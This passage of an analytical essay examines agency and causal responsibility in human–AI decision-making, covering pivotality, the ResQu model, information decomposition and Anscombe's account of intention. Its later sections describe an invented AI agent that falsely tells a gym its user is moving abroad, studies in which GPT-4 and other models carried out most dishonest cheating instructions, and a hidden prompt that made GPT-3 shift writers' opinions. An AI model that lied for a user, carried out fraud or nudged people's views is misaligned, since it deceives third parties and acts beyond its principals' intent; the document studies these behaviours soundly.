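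Timaite and Castelle's comparison is too weak to support their conclusion that the concept of agency in this research was incoherent. They chose the six definitions as exemplary after a search for much-cited work, so the result does not show how common it was to leave out accountability. More importantly, the omission is a fault only if agency requires accountability, which is what they set out to show. An engineer in 1995 who wanted a word for programs that steer themselves did not need to say whom to blame. The comparison does show that the word had a much thinner meaning in these definitions than in anthropology. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies can exploit this, because people who see a product as an agent may blame the product instead of its maker.

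They make a similar complaint about some experiments on deception, in which researchers instruct a language model to pursue a goal and then report that it deceived people to achieve it. In their view, these researchers have already treated the model as an agent with a duty to follow instructions, so for the researchers it is an agent. However, an experiment can test whether the model's output misled people, and whether it would have done so if deception had not served the goal, regardless of whether anyone calls the model an agent.

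In *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024) describe agency as a "socially granted license". This is nearly literal for driverless cars, because California has both granted and revoked permission for them to operate, as Timaite and Castelle point out.

### Whether an attribution can be mistaken

If being an agent consists only in being treated as one, a whole community cannot be wrong about who is an agent. But suppose the benefits office signs its letters "Anna Weber", and claimants, journalists and the appeal tribunal all treat Anna as the person who decides. They are all wrong, because nobody of that name works at the office. A defender of the attributive view can answer that people would withdraw the attribution once they knew the truth. But then agency depends on what well-informed people would say, and so largely on the facts they would need to know.

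Denying agency can also be a mistake, and often a worse one. A paralysed patient may be awake and trying to answer a question while everyone at her bedside believes she is unconscious and doesn't treat her as an agent. The defender could say that she lacks the status and ought to have it, but she ought to have it because she can think and try. Timaite and Castelle themselves report the worry that definitions based on adult human minds may exclude children. If children were agents only where people said so, it is hard to see what would be wrong with excluding them.

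Timaite and Castelle also need to allow for mistaken attributions when they criticise "agency washing", by which a company escapes liability for what its software does. If the public came to accept the software as the agent, a simple attributive view would imply that the company was right. Their best reply is that attributions can be inconsistent. A company is inconsistent if it calls its software the decision-maker but gives nobody a way to hold the software to account, because it then grants the software only part of an agent's status.

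Anicker's idea of a licence is helpful, though it may limit the attributive view. A state decides who has a driving licence, but not who is able to drive. Similarly, society can decide who must answer for a stopped payment, but not whether the scoring model would respond to a change in the law.

### Only human beings

Some philosophers would avoid these problems by reserving the word "agent" for people. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues note that people explain an action by its purpose, as when a woman opened the window to air the room, and a natural event by its causes, as when a gust of wind blew it open. They argue that a computer's behaviour, like a natural event, should be explained by its causes. A computer can have morally important effects, but they would rather call it a "factor" or a "cause" than an agent.

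Fritz and colleagues criticize the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose "levels of abstraction" resemble the frames of Abel and colleagues. For Floridi, a program that rates job applications counts as an agent if the observer sees only applications going in and ratings coming out, because it then appears interactive, autonomous and adaptive. If its ratings discriminate against women, he considers it a moral agent too, although not responsible for the discrimination. Fritz and colleagues reply that avalanches and falling roof tiles also harm people without being moral agents. They add that people can correct or switch off a faulty program without calling it a moral agent, and that doing so might let those responsible for the program excuse themselves too early. They also reject Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that moral agency emerges from the interaction of people and technology, because it leaves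 no particular person to hold responsible.

These are good reasons to be careful with the phrase "moral agent", but weaker reasons to deny that anything except a human can act. A cat stalking a bird seems to be doing something, though nobody holds it morally responsible. And a word may be accurate even if it has harmful effects.

According to *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024), Davidson held that the beliefs and intentions behind an action require concepts of truth and falsity, which only beings with language have. Software now uses language fluently, so a defender of this argument has to show that it does so without grasping those concepts. Noller (2024) comes close to the human-only view without such an argument, by treating AI as an extension of human agency and part of human life and purposes. On either view, the caseworker, her managers and the developers are the agents in the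 benefits office, and the model is part of how they act.

### Only living systems

Enactivists hold that a mind arises from a living body's active engagement with its environment. They object to the first step of Abel's argument, which draws the agent's boundary. In their view, a genuine agent draws its own boundary by continually producing and maintaining itself, whereas a designer or observer draws the boundary of a machine. Tomczyk sets out three conditions from the enactivists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, whose definition Abel and colleagues also use. An agent must be a distinct individual, it must be the source of its activity, and it must regulate that activity by its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards glucose meets these conditions because glucose helps keep it alive. A person with Parkinson's disease is not the agent of her tremors, although they originate inside her, because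 they serve no goal of hers.

*Transforming Agency* (2024) concludes that language models fail these conditions because they do not sustain themselves as individuals, their developers set their norms in training, and they mostly react to input. Software that turns a language model into an agent can let the model initiate more of its own activity, but does not give it norms of its own.

The strength of this account is that it explains why a goal belongs to the system and is not just a useful description. It is less clear why such a goal must come from staying alive. A hunger strike for a political cause is as clear a case of action as any. Tomczyk grants that writing a book or voting does not directly serve the body's survival, and assigns such activities to the person instead of the organism. Once the account allows norms that do not directly serve survival, its supporters need another reason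 to rule out a machine that acquires lasting aims without being alive, and Tomczyk does not rule one out.

Enactivists also rely on the observer. When a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten is not the source of its movement. But the philosopher Fred Cummins points out that the source is internal if we treat the cat family as a single system. Tomczyk builds on this to argue that a person and a device can together be an agent, because the living person supplies the norms and the activity. A critic could reply that if the person supplies both, she is the agent and the device is her tool.

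In Tomczyk's version, the caseworker is still the clearest agent in the benefits office. A person and a device form one system only if they continuously influence each other, which the caseworker and the model do not. The pharmacist and her coding agent come closer to doing so. It is doubtful that the office as a whole is an agent, because a group's norms must come from within the group and the law gives a benefits office its purpose. However, its managers and staff may develop aims of their own.

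## Measuring each party's share of a joint action

One can ask how much the caseworker, the model and the managers each contributed to a stopped payment without deciding which unit is the agent. This is a question about causal responsibility, or how much a party's own contribution determines the outcome, rather than blame or legal liability. Researchers have proposed several measures of causal responsibility, and their results can differ widely. For one spoiled container of milk in an Israeli dairy, one measure gives a worker a score of 1 and another gives the same worker 0.

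### Pivotality

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure a party's responsibility by how many other things would have to change before that party's choice became decisive. Researchers often call this measure pivotality. If the smallest such number is N, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), and a party whose choice was not a cause at all scores 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. At 6–5, N is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. The measure is designed for cases like the 11–0 election, where, on the obvious test of whether the outcome would have been different if a party had chosen otherwise, nobody caused the victory.

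Suppose two officials both approve a payment. If either approval would have been enough, one official's choice becomes decisive only if the other refuses, so N is 1 and each official has a responsibility of 1/2. If the rules require both approvals, each choice is already decisive, so N is 0 and each official has a responsibility of 1.

Pivotality describes how close each party came to being decisive. It does not divide the outcome among them, so although the two halves add up to 1, the two ones add up to 2. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, does give shares that add up to 1. It averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, report that Friedenberg and Halpern used it to divide blame within groups. For the two officials, however, the Shapley value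 is 1/2 each whether the rules require one approval or two, so unlike pivotality, it does not distinguish between the two rules.

In the benefits office, the payment stopped only because the model flagged the file and the caseworker then decided against the claimant. Each therefore has a responsibility of 1. The managers also have a responsibility of 1 if the caseworker would have let the payment through given twelve minutes instead of four. These scores confirm the causal claim, but because they are equal, they can't be used to rank the three contributions.

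The scores also depend on which variables the modeller includes, much as the tests for agency did. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. Adding a variable for whose rock hits leaves Suzy's score at 1/2 but lowers Billy's to 0. Most people would prefer the second model because they already think that Billy did not break the bottle.

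### From responsibility to blame

Models of this kind, called structural causal models, consist of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others, so one can set a variable by hand and work out what would follow. Chockler and Halpern also use them to define blame, which depends on what a person knew or should have known. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But as far as each marksman knew, there was a one in ten chance that he would be the one to kill the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

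Qi and colleagues apply structural causal models to arrangements with a human in the loop. They compare a policy a with an alternative a′, and define the blameworthiness of choosing a as the amount by which it makes a bad outcome φ more likely:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′)}

They then reduce this figure if the policy saves money or time. In a simulation with chest X-rays, a small neural network diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. A standard accuracy score was 0.896 when the stronger network handled every X-ray and 0.831 when the two shared the work.

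Qi and colleagues also assign responsibility for single errors. The doctor would have avoided 73 of the errors, and they hold the small network and the designers of its flagging mechanism responsible for these. In another 85 cases the doctor would have been wrong too. The network had referred only two of these to the doctor, whom they hold responsible for those two. They hold the network and the designers responsible for the other 83, although asking the doctor would have changed nothing, because they think an AI system should always consider asking for help. This is a sensible standard of conduct, but a result that depends on it no longer measures causal responsibility. It is also unclear how well the figures apply to real doctors, who may grow careless or overrule a correct diagnosis.

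Pivotality is also of limited use to designers of such systems, because it assigns responsibility for one known event in a world without chance, while they want to know what a person will contribute on average over thousands of future cases. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) partly addresses this by defining degrees of responsibility for groups whose actions have uncertain results. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, started from information theory instead.

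### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the variation in what a system does comes from the person alone. They use entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. If X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's output, and the person has the final word, her responsibility is

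Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. A score of 0 means that the machine's output completely determines her choice, and a score of 1 means that her choice is independent of it.

Suppose that for one week the caseworker decides on 100 files, including the ones that the model did not flag. The model flags 20, and she stops 18 of those payments. Of the 80 unflagged payments she stops 4. The calculation runs as follows:

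1. She stops 22 payments in all. For a probability of 0.22, the entropy H(X) is 0.760 bits.
2. Among the flagged files she stops 90 per cent, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.469 bits. Among the unflagged files she stops 5 per cent, which leaves 0.286 bits.
3. Weighted by the number of files, H(X|Y) = 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.323 bits.
4. Her responsibility is 0.323 / 0.760, or about 0.42.

The second form of the equation gives the same result, since H(X,Y) is 1.045 bits and H(Y) is 0.722. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints the numerator of this form as H(X,Y) − H(X), which would give 0.37.

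If the caseworker stops every flagged payment and no others, the model's output determines all her decisions and she scores 0, which is the right score for rubber-stamping. But if she tosses a coin for each file, her decisions are independent of the model's output and she scores 1, the highest possible responsibility.

This result follows from Douer and Meyer's explicit assumption that the combined system has no internal noise. Their model therefore attributes to the human whatever the machine leaves undetermined, whether she reads carefully or tosses a coin. One could defend the result by saying that causal responsibility has nothing to do with the quality of a decision, since someone who decides by coin does determine what happens and the machine does not. But her decisions are then as independent of the claimants' files as of the machine's output, so the score is not evidence of deliberation.

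The measure can also be too low. A caseworker who reads every file closely and reaches the same verdict as an accurate model without looking at its output scores 0, just as the rubber-stamper does. Douer and Meyer could answer that they measure only the unique human contribution, and that hers duplicates the model's. That position is consistent, but it means an office cannot use a low score to show that its staff have stopped thinking. If she never stops a payment, H(X) is 0 and the score is undefined.

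### Factory items and a container of milk

To test whether people behave as the model predicts, Douer and Meyer had 60 students play quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. An automated aid also classified each item, and a square on the screen turned red if the aid classified it as defective and green if it did not. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

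The experimenters gave half the students rectangles whose lengths overlapped heavily, so these students could not be very accurate. Every student worked with a weak aid, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and with a good one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. The ResQu prediction for each combination assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the aid is.

| Student | Aid | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
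|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Good | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | Good | 47% | 60% |

As predicted, students contributed less when the aid was better and more when they could tell good items from bad ones themselves. The predictions were furthest off for less accurate students with a good aid. These students should almost always have followed the aid, but they overrode it often, which made their share of responsibility higher than predicted and their judgments less accurate than the aid's alone.

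In a second experiment, 30 students, all working with heavily overlapping rectangles, used two good aids. One matched the students' own incentives. The other had a threshold its designers chose to catch more defects, and it also turned red for 65 per cent of the good items. The model predicts that a rational student's responsibility rises from 12 per cent with the first aid to 73 per cent with the second. The students' actual responsibility was 43 per cent with the first and 85 per cent with the second.

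The correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98 across the six conditions of the two experiments, so the model puts the conditions in roughly the right order. However, measured responsibility was higher than predicted in five of the six. Douer and Meyer attribute the largest gaps to students who overestimated their own abilities. Inconsistency may also have contributed, because a student who treats identical items differently for no reason raises measured responsibility. The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured values, but depended most on how good the aid seemed.

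Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee a meaningful human contribution. They cite a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises a shot whenever a light goes on. She has full authority to refuse, but no information of her own to base a refusal on. The conclusion does not depend on the coin-toss problem, because the operator scores 0.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the ResQu model to a dairy. When a sensor signals that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals that a container is empty when it still holds milk. The operator can usually remember which containers are full, and he is right about 90 per cent of the time, but the signal is right 99.975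 per cent of the time. Even when he believes that the container is full, the probability that it is empty is 99.8 per cent. Ruining a container costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to look inside costs 750 in lost production, so the cheapest policy is always to act on the signal. An operator who follows this policy has a ResQu responsibility of zero.

Five people at the dairy then judged a case in which an operator had obeyed a false signal and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the man bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the two managers and a production worker gave similar ratings. These results are anecdotal, since only one person represented each job.

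Pivotality supports the four. If the operator had not pressed the button, the milk would have been safe, so N is 0 and his responsibility is 1. The two results are compatible because pivotality measures responsibility for this one loss, whereas ResQu averages over all the signals he obeys. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) later extended the model to single past events and separately measured how much the person contributed to forming the information behind a decision.

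The supervisor also argued that the operator could have called a colleague, an option the calculation leaves out. On the dairy's figures, a call that settled the question would be worth making whenever the operator suspected a false signal, provided it cost less than about 11 shekels. If the model included such calls, the best policy would no longer be to obey blindly, and the operator's score would no longer be zero.

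### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

ResQu compares the person's choices only with the machine's output, so it does not separate judgment from noise. Partial information decomposition adds a target, such as whether the claimant was overpaid, and measures the information each party's contribution provides about that target. Coin tosses provide no information about overpayments, so they receive no credit when this is the target.

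The method starts from mutual information, written I(H;Y), which is the amount by which knowing H reduces the uncertainty about Y. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide what a human H and an AI system A together reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(H,A;Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red(H,A;Y) + Syn(H,A;Y)

Unique information (Un) comes from one party only, redundant information (Red) is available from either, and synergy (Syn) is available only from the two together. Riedl and Rosas propose that a joint result counts as "emergent", or more than the sum of its parts, only if there is some synergy.

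The clearest example is the logical operation "exclusive or". A driver reaches a junction where the correct turn is equally likely to be left or right. A navigation system names a turn, but there is a 50% chance that its map is mirrored, and only the driver knows whether it is.

| System names | Map | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Normal | Left |
| Left | Inverted | Right |
| Right | Normal | Right |
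| Right | Inverted | Left |

Someone who hears only "left" still has an even chance of going wrong, as does someone who knows only that the map is inverted. Each piece of information alone provides 0 bits about the correct turn. Together they determine the turn, providing 1 bit, all of it synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives a similar example in which one source holds a message scrambled by a random bit and the other holds that bit.

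Synergy is fragile. If the driver forgets about the map, the system's advice becomes worthless even though the system works as before. If both had known the way, the information would have been redundant and either could have failed without harm. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, and they report evidence for it from language models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that disabling highly synergistic attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, damaged performance on complex tasks far more than disabling redundant ones.

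Synergy does not guarantee success either. In an experiment by Riedl, groups of ten AI agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups improved when they had both synergy and redundancy, meaning that the agents worked toward the same goal while playing different roles. Neither property alone predicted how well a group did.

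With two sources, the decomposition has three equations for four unknown parts, so the researcher has to choose a definition for one of them. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(H;Y) and I(A;Y). *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the competing definitions, and Riedl and Rosas concede that some of the properties people want from them are incompatible. The choice makes no difference in the junction example, because each source alone provides no information about Y and so the redundancy is zero. In most real cases, the amount of synergy depends partly on the definition. The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to add the managers, the developers and the claimant.

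### Answers written with a chatbot

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) is the most detailed application to people and AI. It reanalyses data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, drawn from a pool of 396 questions. Each person first answered three questions alone and then worked on others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones.

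Alone, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with Llama raised a person's accuracy by 16 percentage points and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. Llama helped even though it did worse alone than the average person. The gap between the two models shrank from 32 points to about six when people worked with them.

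A gain is not yet synergy, because people may simply have copied correct answers. Riedl and Rosas use the study to rule out the alternatives one at a time:

1. The gain is not unique human information, because people improved on questions that neither they nor the AI could answer alone.
2. It is not unique AI information, because people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve, where its own answer is worth almost nothing.
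3. It is not redundant information, because redundancy cannot exceed what the weaker source knows, and on the hardest questions people alone know very little.
4. What remains must be synergy.

The second step is the weakest. Riedl and Weidmann class a question as unsolvable for the AI unless the model got it right more than half the time when tested alone. A question that the model gets right in four attempts out of ten therefore counts as unsolvable, though the model may well answer it correctly in conversation. The model may also give a wrong answer along with the right formula, which the person then applies correctly. The decisive information then came from the AI alone, but the analysis doesn't count it because it records only whether the AI's answer was right. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that this is a rough measure of what the AI contributed and think it makes their estimate of synergy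 conservative, but it could also make the estimate too high.

A separate analysis avoids part of this difficulty. Some participants gave a provisional answer before consulting the chatbot on the same question. In 3,038 such trials, Riedl and Weidmann found positive synergy between the person's first answer and the AI's in relation to whether the final answer was correct. They point out that choosing at random between the two answers would also produce some synergy, so they looked at the 1,395 trials in which exactly one answer was correct. In those trials, the rate at which people kept their own correct answer and the rate at which they adopted the AI's correct answer added up to 1.47. The total would be 1 if people chose without regard to which answer was correct, so they could evidently tell, some of the time, which one to believe.

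Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with a dataset by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers. They judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Some worked alone. The others saw an AI system's answer, its confidence and in some conditions an explanation, but could not reply to it. On average, people with advice beat both the AI and people working alone. But their accuracy rose by between 6 and 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by between 11 and 14 when it was wrong. They did worse than unaided people on all 23 questions the AI got wrong.

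This is good evidence that the method does not find the same benefit everywhere, but weaker evidence that conversation made the difference, because the two datasets also differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants. In the second dataset, the AI's wrong answer could not change, whereas a chatbot that usually gets a question wrong can still get it right when a user asks again. An experiment that gave everyone the same system but randomly let only some people reply to it would separate these explanations.

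People's ability to work with the AI correlated only moderately (0.34) with their ability to solve problems alone. People whose prompts took account of what the chatbot knew did better with it but no better alone. Riedl and Weidmann suspect that this kind of perspective-taking produces the benefit, though they note that their design cannot establish it. If a stronger model answers nearly every question on a multiple-choice test correctly, a person can add little, as Douer and Meyer would also predict.

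### Synergy without interaction

Synergy does not require the parties to interact, so it does not by itself establish the constitutive claim, even though it belongs to neither party alone. At the junction, for example, the navigation system and the person who knows about the map could each send a note to a stranger, who would work out the correct turn. Together, the two notes would carry the same full bit of synergy, even if the system and the person had never communicated with each other.

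The two officials are a less contrived example. Suppose that each approves half of all payments, independently of the other, and that either approval is enough. The two decisions together determine whether the money goes out, so they provide 0.81 bits of information about that outcome. Each decision alone provides 0.31 bits. On the common definition of redundancy, the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy. This synergy comes entirely from the rule that combines the approvals, so it would be the same if the officials worked in different cities. Riedl and Weidmann make the same mathematical point, noting that any pair who succeed whenever either would have succeeded alone will show substantial synergy.

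Riedl and Rosas even count a person's forgotten knowledge as synergy if it surfaces only in conversation with the AI. By that standard, a knot in a handkerchief that reminds someone of an appointment also produces synergy. The definition is consistent, but few people would conclude that the handkerchief is part of the remembering itself.

The best evidence that working with AI involves more than choosing between two answers comes from questions that both partners were likely to get wrong. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, on these questions, the success rate of people who were especially good at working with AI was 7 percentage points higher than the chance that at least one partner would have been right alone, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 13.5. Choosing well between the partners' separate answers cannot explain this difference, so some of these people probably reached solutions through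 the exchange. However, the comparison allows each partner only one independent attempt, and a user can ask a chatbot several times.

The causal claim can hold even when neither partner could have reached the solution alone. A mathematician may prove a theorem only because of a colleague's remark, and the proof can still be hers. Synergy measures how an outcome depends on several contributions, and an experiment that varies those contributions can show that they are joint causes. The constitutive claim also requires that the exchange be a step in the action itself, as taking a bearing is a step in fixing a ship's position. In the benefits office, an overpayment might be detectable only by combining the model's score with the caseworker's reading. It would be just as detectable if she had never seen the score and a clerk had combined the two, so the synergy does not show that her exchange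 with the model was part of the action.

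## How intentions form and change when people delegate to AI

On the standard account, an action depends on someone's intention, which measures of causal responsibility leave out. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give the example of a man drawing a robot. If asked why he is moving his pencil, he can say that he is drawing a robot, and if asked why he is doing that, he can say that he is enthusiastic about AI. He knows what he is doing without watching his hand, which Anscombe called "practical knowledge". But if he has been humming without noticing and someone asks why, he can only reply that he wasn't aware of it, so the humming was not intentional.

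Suppose a man drawing a robot has an AI tool draw its arm. When a friend asks why he shaded it that way, he says this is just how it came out. He has to look at the picture to learn what is in it, as a stranger would. Zhang and Varshney conclude that such tools can reduce a person's practical knowledge. The loss is small here because he can redraw the arm if he dislikes it. The loss matters more when software affects other people before its user has seen what it did.

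### From a wish to a result

By late 2026, companies were selling personal agents that send email and make purchases through the user's own accounts. In an invented case, a woman uses one to leave her gym:

1. Her wish is to stop paying for a gym she no longer visits.
2. The goal she states is to get out of the contract as cheaply as possible.
3. The agent's optimisation target is the amount of money saved.
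4. The means it selects is an email telling the gym that she is moving to Portugal, because the contract waives the £120 exit fee for members who leave the country.
5. The result is that the gym cancels her membership without a fee.

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to cancel her gym membership, and the agent emails the manager, falsely, that she is moving to Portugal. She can say why she gave the agent this task and why she wanted to leave the gym. If the manager asks why she told him she was moving, she can only say that she didn't know she had. So she left the gym intentionally but did not lie intentionally, although both happened through the same email. Her reasons explain the goal she gave the agent but not the means it used. The lie served her purpose, since people who move abroad pay no fee, but she did not act for that reason.

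If a human assistant had sent the email, he could have continued the chain. Zhang and Varshney borrow the term "epistemic deferment" for this. A sailor may not know why he is hauling a rope, but he can pass the question to the captain, who does. They argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it is not conscious and its explanations only simulate giving reasons. But consciousness may not matter so much for the woman's own agency. If the agent had accurately told her what it was about to send and why, she would have known what she was doing when she let it go ahead, even if the agent understood nothing.

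The gap between her wish and the agent's target also has a simple formal version. Let U(a) be how good an action a is by the person's own values, and V(a) how good it is by the goal she states, which is a proxy for U. The system picks the action a* with the highest V, and her loss is the difference between the best available action and the one she got, both judged by U:

a* = argmax V(a)

Loss = max U(a) − U(a*)

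Here V is the money saved, in pounds. If she would rather lose £200 than have anyone lie in her name, then U equals V minus 200 for any action that involves a lie.

| Action | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the gym for a discount on the fee | 40 | 40 |
| Find someone to take over the contract | 70 | 70 |
| Say that she is moving to Portugal | 120 | −80 |

The agent picks the lie. Finding someone to take over the contract would have been best by her own values. She values that option at 70 and the lie at −80, so her loss is 150. A language model does not literally score every option like this, but the gap can arise in the same way. She could forbid lies in her instructions, but the agent might then mention in the email a knee operation it had found in her inbox.

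If she minded lying only a little, say as much as losing £20, the lie would have a U of 100 and her loss would be zero. She still would not have intended the lie, because she didn't know about it. A system can therefore do what a person would have wanted even though she never intended it. A less innocent user might expect the agent to lie, and state a vague goal to avoid asking for the lie herself.

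### Cheating in a die-roll experiment

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether vague instructions make people more willing to cheat. In their first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. One group reported the rolls directly, and the other participants had to instruct a program to report them.

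| Instruction | What participants did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Said which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest dataset to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

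In a second study, 205 people reported the rolls themselves and another 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of the 596 delegated, whichever kind of instruction they had to give, and they were about as honest as the people in the first study.

Part of the fall in honesty from 95 per cent to about 15 with the dial probably comes from how Köbis and colleagues classified its seven positions. They counted only one as honest, so anyone who moved the dial a single step towards profit counted as a partial cheat. Someone who set it at random would have been "honest" one time in seven, or 14 per cent, which is almost exactly the observed rate. But the dial did increase cheating, and participants were not choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, between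 a third and a half of the cheats chose maximum profit, whereas random choice among the six dishonest positions would give one in six. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

Köbis and colleagues predicted more cheating with examples and goals, because neither requires people to spell out the lie. They did not expect honesty to fall with rules, where a participant who wanted to cheat had to specify, for instance, that the program should report a 1 as a 6. So avoiding explicit instructions cannot fully explain the cheating. It may be easier to give one dishonest instruction in advance than to enter one false number after another.

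### Who intended the cheating

When participants give the program rules, their intention is plain, because someone who has it turn a 1 into a 6 can say exactly why. A participant who understood the task and set the dial to maximum profit also intended the false reports, even if she might say she only asked for money and didn't know which rolls the program would change. She knew that her pay depended only on the reported numbers, so false reports were the only way to earn more than the rolls were worth. They were her means to the money, not a side effect. The woman leaving her gym is in a different position because she could have saved money honestly.

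Some participants may not have thought through where the profit would come from. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions tempt people because they can cheat without having to see themselves as dishonest. This is a difficulty for Anscombe's test, which relies on what people can say about their own actions. Someone who has avoided thinking about the source of the profit may sincerely say she didn't know. The test could instead use what she would have said if she had been honest with herself, but that is much harder to find out.

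It would be far-fetched to say that the program intended anything. When participants set a goal, it picked one of the ten numbers at random, raised or lowered it, and repeated this until the total matched the setting on the dial. The researchers devised this procedure, but they were not after the money. A supporter of distributed agency could say that the false reports belong to all three together, because the participant supplied the goal, the researchers the method and the program the numbers. This is true as a claim about causes. On the standard account, however, the participant intended enough of what happened for the cheating to be hers, just as someone who hires a forger intends the forgery without knowing which pen he will use.

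In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person and for a language model. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. Another 975 people and GPT-4 were then given the instructions. The Max Planck Institute reports that people complied with 42 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, even though complying would have earned them a bonus, while GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent.

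The researchers repeated the comparison with a game in which participants earned money and then declared it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. When the instructions were to declare nothing, people complied 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 61 per cent. But people and GPT-4 refused to cheat equally often, declaring the full income in 35 per cent of cases. The gap in compliance arose because 39 per cent of the people cheated less than instructed by declaring part of the income, which GPT-4 did only 4 per cent of the time.

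GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied with most fully dishonest instructions in both tasks. Compliance fell most when the user's instructions ended with a sentence expressly forbidding false reports. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about the agents people use now. But human and machine delegates differ in more than their compliance rates. A person who carries out a dishonest instruction must first form her own intention to do so, which gives someone other than the instructor a chance to refuse. Delegating to software removes that chance unless developers build in an equivalent safeguard.

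### Writing suggestions that change opinions

In the die-roll task, people had a reason to want money before they touched the dial. Software can also affect what a person wants to do or say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3 that argued for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who saw the suggestions were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

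When a participant argued strongly against the view GPT-3 had been instructed to promote, its suggestions began to agree with the participant. To prevent this, Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the last sentence of the text. The experiment therefore shows what a strongly biased assistant can do. An ordinary one might have reinforced whatever opinion the writer started with.

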